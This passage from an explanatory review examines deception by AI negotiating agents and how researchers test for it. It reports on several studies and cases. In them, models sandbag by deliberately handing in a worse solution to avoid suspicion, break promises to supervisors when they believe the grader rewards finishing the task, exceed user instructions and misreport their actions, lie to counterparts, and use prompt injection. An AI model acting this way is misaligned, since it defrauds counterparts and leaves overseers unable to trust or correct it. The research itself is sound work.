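| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 52% → 68% | 3.62 → 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 40% → 60% | 3.02 → 3.42 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 44% → 56% | 3.54 → 3.78 |

In the study by Ying and colleagues, the models lied in most contests before the revision and lost nearly all of them. Afterwards they won at least four times as often while making only 3% to 16% more false claims. The researchers infer that deception wins contests, but something other than the amount of lying must have improved, perhaps the quality of the lies or the models' grasp of what the client wanted.

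The researchers also steered the revisions in three ways. A neutral path gave no guidance about honesty, an honesty-guided path asked for truthful strategies, and a deception-guided path encouraged misleading ones. Gemini and Qwen made false claims in 82% of turns on the neutral path. These figures match those for agents explicitly allowed to deceive, so "neutral" may refer only to the revision guidance. Kimi won 90% of its contests on the deception-guided path, while Gemini won all of its own on the honesty-guided path.

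That last result doesn't make it clear that Gemini was honest. It made false claims in fewer turns, only about 40%, but if the paper's counts are taken at face value, it made more than five per contest, compared with about 3.7 on the neutral path. The paper describes this as "rhetorical intensity", although it defines the measure as a count of deceptive claims.

Deceptive strategies also transferred better in a small test. After revising its instructions in one scenario, a deception-guided Qwen won in all nine new ones, while an honesty-guided Qwen won in 67%, or six of the nine. The paper's claim that deception is "evolutionarily stable" goes beyond this evidence, because a stable strategy has to compete successfully with alternatives over many generations, and these agents revised their instructions only once. Their clients also could not check anything or remember who had lied to them,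 and the researchers acknowledge that the simulation may miss the effects of long-term reputation.

### What would make honesty pay

A lie that is profitable today may cost the seller later business. Suppose the rice buyer returns each week with probability δ, and each false minimum has a probability *d* of coming to light, after which the buyer never comes back. An honest seller earns 0.50/(1 − δ) over the whole relationship. A seller whose lies are believed until then earns 0.80/(1 − δ(1 − *d*)). Honesty earns more if

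$$d > 0.6\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

If the buyer returns nine times out of ten, honesty is the better policy once the chance of discovery exceeds about 7%. That threshold rises to 60% if the buyer returns half the time. If the buyer won't return, honesty is never the better policy, whatever the chance of discovery.

An agent can learn this only if its reward covers the whole relationship. If developers score each negotiation separately, every successful lie earns 80 cents and the scores leave out the lost customer. None of these training studies scored more than one negotiation at a time. Miceli-Barone and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their agents had no memory of earlier negotiations.

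Reputation also deters some lies more than others. Buyers rarely find out what a seller would really have accepted, so *d* is small for a false minimum. It is larger for an invented rival or a false claim about the goods. Training that rewarded long relationships might therefore stop an agent from telling only the lies that people can check. Checking a claim during the talks has a similar effect. If every buyer who catches the $1.60 lie leaves, and no others do, the lie stops paying once buyers catch it more than 37.5% of the time.

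Lost deals can matter even in a single negotiation. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran a tournament at MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and met in about 120,000 negotiations. Agents whose instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, reached deals more often. In negotiations over several issues, this earned them more points overall, although they earned fewer than colder agents in the deals that both kinds closed. Dominant agents claimed more per deal.

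The result shows that a pleasant negotiator can do well, but not that an honest one can. A warm agent may still lie about its limit, and its friendly manner may make the lie more believable. The tournament also scored the impression that agents left on their counterparts, which gave them a reason to be agreeable that a price-only reward does not provide. But a counterpart who never learns of a lie has no reason to give the liar a lower score. In the paltering experiments, people rated misleading buyers poorly for honesty only after the researchers had told them the truth. Effective tactics in the tournament also included prompt injection, which means slipping instructions for the other side's model into a message.

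The most direct remedy is to change the fourth premise by penalising falsehoods. According to Miceli-Barone and colleagues, Liao and others did this in 2022 by training a small bargaining language model with a reward that took into account the findings of a hand-written falsehood detector. Abdulhai and colleagues have also used reinforcement learning to make dialogue less deceptive.

In the rice example, a believed lie gains the seller an extra 30 cents. If a detector catches a share *h* of lies and the agent loses *c* for each one caught, lying stops being profitable when *h* × *c* is more than 30 cents. A detector that catches 60% of lies would need a penalty of just over 50 cents. Developers can easily penalize false minimums during training, because they know the real minimum and can compare it with what the agent says. The multi-buyer seller quickly stopped selling below cost, which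 suggests that an agent could learn such a rule quickly.

The harder problem is that the agent could learn another way to mislead buyers. A detector that looks for false minimums would miss the seller's true but misleading remark about turning down $1.40 that morning. If that remark raises the price nearly as much as the lie did and draws no penalty, training will reinforce it.

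## Hiding from the other side and hiding from one's own principal

A penalty for lying works only if somebody finds the lies. A seller who doesn't read the transcripts has to rely on the agent's account of how it sold the rice, and that account can mislead the seller just as the agent's messages can mislead the buyer. People call both deception. Negotiators expect a seller's agent to keep the seller's minimum price from the buyer, and many accept lies about it, but no bargaining convention lets the agent mislead the seller about what it did.

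### Four combinations

The table sorts cases by whom the agent keeps in the dark and whether its principal agreed to this.

| Who doesn't know | The principal authorised it | The principal did not authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpart | A seller asks the agent to keep the $1.00 minimum secret | A seller asks for honest bargaining, but the agent invents a rival offer of $1.70 |
| Principal | A landlord asks the agent to withhold applicants' names until it has agreed a rent, to avoid bias | The agent tells the seller about the good price but not about the invented rival |

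The landlord knows what the agent is withholding and can ask for the names at any time, so the agent creates no false belief.

An agent belongs in both cells of the right-hand column if it gets a good price through a fraud its user never learns about. Suppose the buyer pays $1.80 because of the invented rival, and the agent reports, "Sold for $1.80 after some firm negotiating." The report may be true, but it palters, because it leads the seller to believe that firmness got the price. The buyer has overpaid, and the seller may have to answer for the fraud under consumer law. The seller also has every reason to give the agent more rice to sell, since they don't know about the fraud.

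Silence is also easier to count as deception when an agent keeps it toward its principal than toward the other side. Sobel's definition, which counts even a seller's silence about a minimum price as deception, seemed too strict for haggling. It suits an agent's report to its principal much better, because informing the principal is part of the agent's job. An agent that leaves a fraud out of its report has misled its principal even if nobody asked about it.

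The principal's approval does not make a tactic fair to the counterpart. Inventing a rival buyer is still fraud when the seller has told the agent to do it. An AI agent may also answer to more than one party. A user might approve stating a false minimum price even though the developer forbids it, as Anthropic's constitution for Claude appears to do.

Often the principal says only "get me the best price", which leaves the agent to guess what it may do. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared what agents in a simulated game said they would do next turn with what they then did. The agents could attack one another. The paper reports that 44% of their statements were dishonest when they had no permission to lie, and 65% when they had it. Most of the increase came from agents that named one target and attacked another. If the first group's instructions didn't mention lying, the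 44% shows how agents behave without guidance rather than how often they disobey. Some of the statements counted as dishonest may also have been changes of plan, as with CICERO.

More permission to deceive did not bring better results in the contests for contracts that Ying and colleagues ran. In contests lasting several turns, some of the stronger models deceived more when their instructions allowed it, but they won 66% of the time, compared with 80% when the instructions did not mention deception. A principal who authorises lying may therefore take on the risk without getting a better deal.

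### A penalty that rewards silence

Training can give an agent a reason to mislead its principal as well as the buyer. In the earlier rice example, an honest sale gained 50 cents, and a sale in which the buyer believed a false minimum gained 80. Suppose the seller dislikes such lies and takes 50 cents off the agent's reward for each one the agent admits.

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
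| Bargains honestly | 50 cents |
| Lies to the buyer and admits it | 30 cents |
| Lies to the buyer and leaves it out of the report | 80 cents |

The seller meant to discourage lying, but the penalty applies only to lies that the agent reports. Training will therefore favour agents that lie and don't report it.

Checking some transcripts helps if the seller checks enough of them. If the seller catches a share *h* of the hidden lies and takes off the same 50 cents for each, a hidden lie earns 80 − 50*h* cents on average. It earns less than honest bargaining only if *h* is above 60%.

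Penalizing hidden lies more heavily than admitted ones works better. If the seller deducts only 30 cents for an admitted lie, the agent earns the same 50 cents as an honest agent, so it gains nothing by lying. If the seller deducts a full dollar for a hidden lie, it needs to catch only 30% of hidden lies to remove the gain from those too.

This pressure exists only if the agent's report affects its reward. The bargaining studies described earlier rewarded agents for the deal and did not ask them to report on it, so training gave them no direct reason to mislead a principal.

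### Agents that misled the people they worked for

In an early example from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues described a simulated trader that concealed its reason for a trade. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite this work as a warning that automated traders may engage in insider trading and deception.

More recent evidence comes from AI systems doing programming and other office work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a case Anthropic reported about its model Claude Mythos. The model got hold of a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

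Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted to know which a model follows when what its user or developer wants conflicts with what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work in training. Normally the grader rewards what the user or developer wants, so an obedient model and one that merely pursues a high score behave alike.

To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They wrote thousands of fictional memos, news articles and other documents, and trained two copies of the model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Stating the grader's wishes in a prompt might not have worked, because the model could have disbelieved the statement or recognised a test.

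Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although they needed it to complete a programming task. The researchers ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
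|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In one transcript, the late version considered what its leadership wanted, decided that the grader would want the task finished, and wrote: "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It made the promise, used the tool and did not tell the user. The researchers picked this transcript for its clarity, so it does not show how often the model reasoned this openly.

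The same pattern appeared in a task where the model could falsify reports to regulators, and in choices unrelated to honesty, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions followed the grader over users and developers more often.

These results come from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and the versions tested had not been through safety training. They also don't show that the model generally tends to deceive supervisors, since the late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed honesty would score well. Training changed how much its honesty depended on what it believed would score well. A negotiator scored only on price might similarly ignore a principal's request for honest bargaining, but Højmark and colleagues did not test negotiators.

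In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). The tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

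A principal should fear that combination most in a negotiating agent. But an inaccurate account can be an honest mistake, so the finding does not establish that the model was trying to mislead anyone. The practical problem for the user is much the same, because they cannot correct an overstep they don't know about.

### Whether lying to buyers leads to lying to the seller

In experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, training negotiators to get better deals made them less honest with their counterparts. It might also make them less honest with their principals, but no bargaining study found so far has tested this. The researchers scored only what agents told the other side about their own limits.

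The closest study of competitive training is about advertising. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Simulated customers, voters and readers chose between pairs of messages, and the models learned to imitate the winning messages. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for falsehoods and other harmful content.

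Such content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Most of the starting rates were low, so small absolute increases produced large percentage increases. For example, Qwen's rate of false posts on social media rose by 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Llama's rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5% under the same training.

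Falsehoods and success are also less closely linked than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in misrepresentation, but the two figures come from different training methods. One version of Qwen misrepresented products about 50% more often after training (in 1.4% of pitches, up from 0.9%), while its sales hardly changed.

El and Zou's models ignored an instruction from the people who deployed them, so their false claims count as unauthorised deception of a counterpart. The main experiments did not require the models to report what they had written, so the results don't show whether a model that misleads customers would also hide this from the people who deployed it.

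The main reason to expect it to spread is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly elsewhere. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, then tested it on parts of the MASK honesty benchmark. On questions where the model had to supply facts, its honesty score was 34.3 after training on wrong mathematics and 56.9 after training on correct mathematics. The corresponding scores for medical advice were 38.0 and 55.1.

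Larger models can show the effect too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose MASK honesty score fell from 56.3% to 46.2% after training on risky financial data. The paper also reports that adjusting the model's internal activity while it wrote could raise the score above its original level.

The results are mixed. Training on wrong mathematics made Hu and colleagues' model more honest on one part of the MASK benchmark. On a second benchmark, the model trained on severely insecure code deceived about as often as the original model (26.8% compared with 26.9%).

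A bigger difficulty is that these benchmarks mix honesty toward the other side with honesty toward the model's own principal. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model assures customers that a product is healthy although it believes the product may contain harmful substances. This misleads customers, perhaps for the company's benefit, so a lower score on such questions does not show that the model has become less honest with the company.

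A model trained to give bad medical advice or write insecure code is failing the person it is supposed to help, so it may learn something general about treating its principal badly. A negotiator that bluffs, however, is usually serving its principal. Human lawyers state false limits to the other side and are still expected to be candid with their clients, and an AI negotiator might also learn to bluff the other side while staying candid with its principal.

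Cheating on a task is a closer comparison, because the agent improves its score by doing something its principal would reject. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Højmark and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. Changing its beliefs about the grader's taste in code shifted its choices by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. In a second model trained to cheat, the shift rose much less, from 2 points to 15.

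Much may therefore depend on whether the agent learns that its principal wants the bluffing. Højmark and colleagues discuss inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that they want the behaviour they are rewarding. This narrows the gap between what they ask for and what they reward, and it partly prevents bad behaviour from spreading. If the same holds for bargaining, an agent that is allowed to state false limits should be safer for its principal than one that is told to be honest but rewarded for lying, as El and Zou's models were.

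Misalignment learned in training may also be easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that 200 harmless training examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Developers who train a negotiator to bluff might get similar protection by adding examples in which it reports honestly to its principal, but nobody has shown this for bargaining.

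Researchers could test this directly by training one seller with permission to state false limits and another with instructions to be truthful, rewarding both only for price. A third seller could learn to bargain with offers alone, to show the effect of training for price without any talk. After each sale, the researchers would ask the seller what it had told the buyer and compare its answer with the transcript. They would need to do the same before training, because an untrained seller may also give inaccurate reports. If only the seller told to be truthful became worse at reporting, the likely cause would be the conflict between its instructions and its reward.

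### People who let an agent do the deceiving

Deception can also start with the principal. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) asked whether people approve of more deception when an agent bargains for them. They had some reason to expect less approval, because de Melo and colleagues had found that people who programmed an agent treated others more fairly than people who acted for themselves. But people often tell human intermediaries, such as lawyers, to act less than ethically.

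In the first study, 741 Americans imagined negotiating for something important, such as a house or a car. Half read that they would negotiate themselves, and half read that they would program an agent to do it. Everyone then rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). Ten of the tactics made up a deception scale. People programming an agent averaged 4.17 on this scale, and people negotiating for themselves averaged 3.86.

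The difference is statistically clear but small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and came mainly from inexperienced negotiators. Experienced negotiators endorsed deception more than novices did when they imagined bargaining in person, but experience made no significant difference when they imagined an agent bargaining for them. In *When Bots Do the Negotiating*, Blumenthal (2020) quotes Lucas's explanation that novices may feel uncomfortable using such tactics themselves but have "no problem programming an agent to do that".

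The deception scale also includes many tactics that bargainers regard as fair. Three of its ten items concern withholding, including hiding one's real bottom line, four concern displays of negative emotion, such as anger meant to win concessions, and the other three involve misrepresentation. Across the whole study, people rated withholding at 5.09 and misrepresentation at 3.69. The 0.31-point difference might therefore reflect a greater willingness to keep secrets or act angry rather than to lie.

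A second study, with 173 people, found a gap of similar size (4.00 compared with 3.74), but the difference was not statistically significant. Both studies asked about imagined negotiations, in which nobody lost money and no counterpart complained.

The third study was more realistic. In it, 190 people each programmed an agent, spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with what was supposedly someone else's agent, and could then reprogram their own. The opponent was really one of the researchers' bots, which bargained either toughly or fairly, in either a nice or a nasty manner. None of the bots lied or withheld information.

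People's approval of deception fell from 4.30 to 3.99 after they negotiated with a fair opponent and rose from 4.10 to 4.32 after a tough one. The fall is the clearer result. The rise was not significant on its own, although Mell and colleagues conclude that meeting a tough negotiator is enough to make people embrace deception. The opponent's manners made no reliable difference.

Mell and colleagues suggest that designers let agents become more deceptive when the other side is tough, warning that users may otherwise be dissatisfied (quoted in Young 2020, *We're more willing to use deceptive tactics*). This advice considers only the user's interests. A tough opponent may be completely honest, as all the bots in their experiment were, and Carson's self-defence argument would not excuse lying to such an opponent.

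Mell and colleagues also describe their questionnaire as a kind of programming language with which people can limit what an agent does for them, a use that better fits the problem of vague instructions. Before the agent starts, a seller could approve hiding the minimum price and forbid inventing rival buyers, and the agent's report could then list which of these tactics it used. But some sellers might prefer to say "get me the best price and spare me the details". They could later truthfully claim not to have known about any fraud, because they had asked not to be told.

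## Behavioural tests that separate deception from bargaining

A single transcript usually fits several explanations of why an agent misled someone. Researchers can narrow them down by rerunning the negotiation with one thing changed, for example to test whether the agent's behaviour depends on being believed.

Suppose the rice seller's agent, whose minimum is $1.00, tells a buyer "I can't go below $1.50." There are at least five possible explanations:

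- It made an error, such as misreading its instructions.
- It has a conditioned habit of saying this when a buyer asks for a lower price, whatever the buyer believes.
- It is role-playing, and writes what a haggling seller in a story would say.
- It is posturing in the conventional way, and expects the buyer to discount the claim.
- It is engaged in tactical deception, and expects the buyer to believe the claim and pay more.

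### Five changes to the negotiation

Researchers could give the agent the same reward for any sale, so that it gains nothing from a higher price. They could tell it that the buyer has already seen its instructions, or that the buyer can check any claim before answering. They could also announce a rule against false statements about limits, or stop the negotiation and ask the agent, on the seller's behalf, for the lowest price it may accept. The table shows what each explanation predicts about the false claim.

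| Explanation | Misleading no longer pays | Buyer knows the minimum | Buyer can check claims | Rules forbid bluffing | Sincere question outside the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | No change | No change | No change | No change | Same wrong figure |
| Conditioned habit | No change without retraining | No change | No change | Little change | True figure, if the usual cue is missing |
| Role-play | Little change while the role stays the same | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | Depends on the character | True figure |
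| Conventional posturing | Stops | May continue as a way of demanding $1.50 | Little change, because exposure costs little | Stops | True figure |
| Tactical deception | Stops | Stops | Stops, or gives way to claims nobody can check | Continues if the agent expects to get away with it | True figure, unless lying pays there too |

Posturing and tactical deception are the hardest to separate because both aim to get a better price. One test is to ban bluffing. This removes the convention that made posturing acceptable, so an agent that was only following custom should stop, but a deceiver has reason to continue if it thinks nobody will find out. Another test is to check the agent's claims. This should deter a deceiver more than a posturing agent, because checking ruins a deception but does little harm to an agent whose exaggeration everybody expected.

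These predictions are rough. For example, an agent playing a ruthless seller may behave like a real deceiver until someone asks it a question outside the role-play.

### Testing the request for worthless books

In the Facebook dialogue, the question is why the agent opened by asking for four books that were worth nothing to it. Most of these tests would not work on the 2017 agent, because it received only its own values and the conversation so far. Researchers had no separate way to tell it that the human could see its values or that the rules forbade feints. Typing "I know you don't want the books" into the chat would be a poor substitute, because the people whose dialogues it learned from never saw each other's values. These limitations also make tactical deception a less likely explanation, since the agent had little means of tracking what the human knew.

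The payoff test is still possible, however, because the human could open by offering the agent both hats, which were worth all 10 of its points. Asking for the books would then gain the agent nothing. If it still asked for them, the request would look like a habit of demanding nearly everything. If it took the hats without asking for the books, the original request would look more like a means of getting the hats. Even this second result would not show tactical deception, because the agent could drop a useless request through its search without considering anyone's beliefs.

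A current language model could play the same game under all five conditions. If the model were told that the human can see its values, a deceiver would have no reason to feign interest in the books, but a posturer might still open by asking for almost everything. If the rules forbade requests for worthless items, the posturer should comply. Checking the model's claims would matter only if the human asked whether the books were worth anything to it, because a request alone contains no claim to check. Asking the model outside the game which items it valued would show whether it had misread its values.

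### Experiments on knowledge, questions and checks

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether models conceal more from someone who does not already know the truth. In the scenario, an automated trader gets a secret tip about a merger, trades on it, and then has to tell its manager, Amy, whether it had non-public information. In some versions, Amy already knows about the tip. Shkolnikov measured the probability the model gave to each answer before one was picked at random, so that a chance result would not be mistaken for a preference.

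The preference for concealment was higher when Amy didn't know than when she did, by 33 percentage points in Google's Gemma 4 and 13 points in Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. Tactical deception would produce a difference like this, unlike a fixed habit. But the difference depended heavily on wording, falling from 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively to only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively. The models may also have produced it without considering what Amy believed, if they had learned that people admit what others already know.

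Changing the payoff was inconclusive as a test. Telling the trader to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would forfeit the gains, but checks did not adequately establish that the models had understood the payoffs.

The bargaining experiments by Erdogan and colleagues could provide a similar test for negotiators. Their agents bargained over the same goods with three levels of information. At the first level, each agent knew only its own value or cost. At the second, it also knew whether a profitable deal existed, and at the third, it knew both the buyer's value and the seller's cost. Counting false cost claims at each level would show whether sellers stop making them when buyers know the truth. Because full disclosure informs both sides, a cleaner test would be to tell only the buyer the other side's figure and let the seller know that the buyer has it.

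Asking an agent a question outside the game can reveal deception only if the answer was fixed beforehand. Shkolnikov told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". All runs were identical up to that point, so none could yet contain its own choice, and the models' later answers varied across the ten options. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9%. Researchers should therefore write the seller's minimum into its instructions. If an agent must choose a limit without writing it down, giving a different figure later does not show that it lied earlier.

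*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Before each conversation, the model read the policy and the customer's record and answered a neutral question about what the company owed. If it answered correctly, it then dealt with a simulated customer under a private business objective that favoured refusing, with no instruction to lie.

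The models made false claims in about a quarter of these cases. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never did so, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in just over half. Ignorance probably doesn't explain why a model denied a refund it had just said the customer should get, but it is harder to rule out for invented fees or deadlines, which the neutral question didn't cover. Conventional posturing is also unlikely, since no bargaining custom lets a company deny a refund it owes. The models may still have been role-playing.

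The same study varied how readily the customer checked claims. The models lied about equally often to trusting and suspicious customers. Among the 11 models that lied often enough to compare, lies succeeded 58% of the time with the most trusting customers and 18% with the most suspicious. A tactical deceiver should therefore have lied less to suspicious customers, provided it could tell they were suspicious. The agents could learn this only from the conversation, so the steady rate is weak evidence that they lied out of habit rather than as a tactic.

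Economic theory predicts a large effect when a seller knows that checking is easy. According to *Verification Required* (2026), buyers then become suspicious of silence, and the truth gradually comes out. Suppose rice sellers have minimums of $1.00, $1.20, $1.40 or $1.60, in equal numbers, and can prove them for free. If all stay silent, buyers assume the average, $1.30, so sellers at $1.40 and $1.60 gain by showing proof. Buyers then assume that silent sellers average $1.10, so the $1.20 seller shows proof as well. Only the $1.00 seller stays silent, so buyers can infer its minimum. A deceiver and an honest seller may therefore behave identically when checking is easy, so researchers also need a condition in which checking is impossible.

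Researchers can use an instruction to be honest as a substitute for a rule against bluffing. Abdulhai and colleagues either gave speakers neutral instructions or told them to be honest, to lie or to succeed at all costs. Comparing the neutral and honest versions shows how much misleading talk stops when speakers are told to be honest.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) describes a test of 18 models in small two-player games. Each model chooses an action and sends the other player a message about it. The researchers vary the payoffs, whether the message comes before or after the action, and whether the instructions discourage deception. They count a mismatch between message and action as deception only if it benefits the model, which excludes mistakes that cost it points. Timing matters because a model that sends its message first may mean what it says and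 then change its plan, as CICERO's developers said it did.

### Buyers who play down their demand

Another approach is to change the agent's private information. A false impression that helps one negotiator may be useless to another, so a deceiver's behaviour should depend on what it is hiding.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain over a supply contract. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The two sides negotiate a quantity and a total payment. A high-demand buyer expects more profit, which the seller would like to share, so the buyer gains by pretending that demand is low. A low-demand buyer has no reason to pretend and wants the seller to believe that its demand is low.

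Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the buyers' messages and private reasoning and labelled each turn. On average, high-demand buyers mimicked low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns, while low-demand buyers did the reverse in 1.3%.

Random error does not explain this difference well, because buyers who confused their figures should err in both directions. Nor did the buyers simply complain of weak demand out of habit. A habit would have led high-demand and low-demand buyers to signal low demand at similar rates, but low-demand buyers did so truthfully in 64.7% of turns, far more often than high-demand buyers pretended to have low demand.

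Most of the mimicry was also subtler than an outright lie. When the classifier used only what messages disclosed, high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 4.0% of turns, and low-demand buyers did the reverse in 1.4%. Both types withheld their demand level in just under half of turns. The higher figure of 13.8% depends partly on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, and Liang and Xu call the inferred rate approximate.

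They also varied the cost of delay, which changes how much a buyer should gain from mimicry. In one condition, each extra round cost the buyer 60% of a deal's value and the seller only 10%. A patient seller who knows that demand is high can exploit such a buyer, so equilibrium theory predicts more mimicry. But high-demand buyers mimicked less often, in 9.2% of turns, compared with 17.8% when each side lost 10% a round.

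This result counts against the idea that the models carefully calculated what the false impression was worth. They may have used a cruder tactic, or had a habit that depended on their private information. But the strongest models mimicked more often than the weakest (11.1% of turns versus 4.5%, across both types of buyer), as one might expect if mimicry takes some reasoning.

### Knowing what the other side wants

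Tactical deception requires working out what someone else believes or wants, and choosing moves that exploit it. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that language models can be good at the first but poor at the second.

In the main experiments, Qwen3-235B agents negotiated the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, colour, delivery and warranty, and each side privately cared about some more than others. The researchers gave some agents a ranked list of the other side's priorities. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers described the seller's main priorities with accuracy above roughly 70%.

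Having a list of the buyer's priorities did not help the seller. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal, sellers averaged 0.446 when neither side had a list and 0.402 when only the seller had one, a drop small enough to be chance. The buyers' gain was clearer, from 0.650 to 0.719. Sellers tended to offer what they thought buyers wanted without getting much in return. In a sample of 123 deals, the final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than how much either side cared about price.

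The researchers then required agents, before each offer, to name something to give up and something to demand. This did not make the deals more efficient, and the share of failed talks among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%.

To profit from pretending to want the worthless books, an agent would have to give them up in return for something valuable, and these agents handled that kind of exchange badly. The informed agents that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested also failed to exploit what they knew. An agent that accurately describes what its counterpart wants is therefore not necessarily using that knowledge to its advantage, and researchers should be more cautious about treating a lucky concession as evidence of a plan.

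The evidence against tactical deception is still indirect because Cosentino and colleagues studied concessions, not false claims. Stating a false limit may be easier than planning a trade over several turns. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, but both models they tested date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better.

### Calculating who gains from a proposal

All these tests require repeated negotiations. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead try to judge a single message in Diplomacy by calculating what would happen if its recipient went along with it.

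Suppose Austria asks Italy to support one of its armies and promises a move in return. Software translates the message into the moves that Austria requests and promises. CICERO's model of the game then estimates what the two countries might otherwise do and how well each combination of moves would turn out for them. Write *u* for a country's expected future reward, with Italy's move first in the brackets and Austria's second. A hat marks a move in the proposal, and a plain *a* marks a move the country might make instead. The method calculates three differences:

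$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bait} &= u_I(\hat a_I, \hat a_A) - u_I(a_I, \hat a_A)\\
\text{switch} &= u_I(\hat a_I, \hat a_A) - u_I(\hat a_I, a_A)\\
\text{edge} &= u_A(\hat a_I, a_A) - u_A(a_I, a_A)
\end{aligned}$$

The bait is what Italy gains by cooperating if Austria keeps its promise. The switch is what Italy loses if it cooperates and Austria breaks the promise. The edge is what Austria gains if Italy cooperates while Austria follows its own plan. A classifier uses these three numbers and the wording of the message to predict whether the message is a lie.

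The researchers tested the method on 1,000 messages from games between people, who had marked 80 of their own messages as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, which is a precision of 95%. But it caught only 24% of all the lies, a measure known as recall. A small Llama model that judged the messages directly caught 55% of the lies, but it flagged nearly half of all messages, and about nine in ten of those it flagged were not lies.

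The method missed 61 lies, including 41 that contained no explicit move and so gave the method no proposal to evaluate. Its one false alarm was a message from Germany, which could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia but kept its word. The method measures the opportunity and incentive to deceive, which an honest player may also have.

On a larger collection of games, including some with CICERO, precision fell to 73%. Reviewers checked the flagged messages by comparing players' promises with the moves they made, so an honest change of plan could count as a lie.

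The method would be less useful for haggling over a single price. If the rice buyer raises an offer by 20 cents, the seller gains 20 cents and the buyer loses 20, whether the seller's reason was true or invented, so the edge would be positive for almost every request. It is better suited to deals with later obligations, such as one where the seller wants payment today and promises better rice tomorrow.

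### When different explanations predict the same behaviour

An agent that stops claiming a false minimum price when the buyer has seen its instructions may only have learned to respond to that cue. Researchers could test this by varying how the buyer learns what the instructions say, perhaps through a forwarded email in one test and an overheard phone call in another. A habit tied to one cue should not carry over to all of them. However, an agent role-playing a shrewd seller would still look like a tactical deceiver in these tests.

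The prompt can also suggest the strategy that researchers hope to detect, in which case the test partly measures whether the model follows the suggestion. Shkolnikov found that spelling out a way to conceal the tip raised the preference for concealment by 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with supplying only a motive.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, as Gemini may have done with the MASK prompts. A model that suspects a test may treat the buyer as fictional and lie more freely, or it may behave better than it would with a real customer.

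An agent that lies only when it expects nobody to check will pass every check it knows about. Researchers can tell the agent that a claim is uncheckable and then compare the claim with the minimum price they assigned, but this works only if the agent believes them. A model that assumes its developers read every transcript might be honest in all five conditions and still lie to buyers once it thought nobody was watching. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely hard to distinguish from an honest model by behaviour alone, which is one reason researchers also study models' reasoning text and internal activations.

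## Evidence from reasoning text and internal activations

An offer shows what an agent asked for, but not why. Some of the agent's reasons may appear in its chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer. Researchers may be able to recover others from its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each word. Both kinds of evidence could help where behavioural tests fail.

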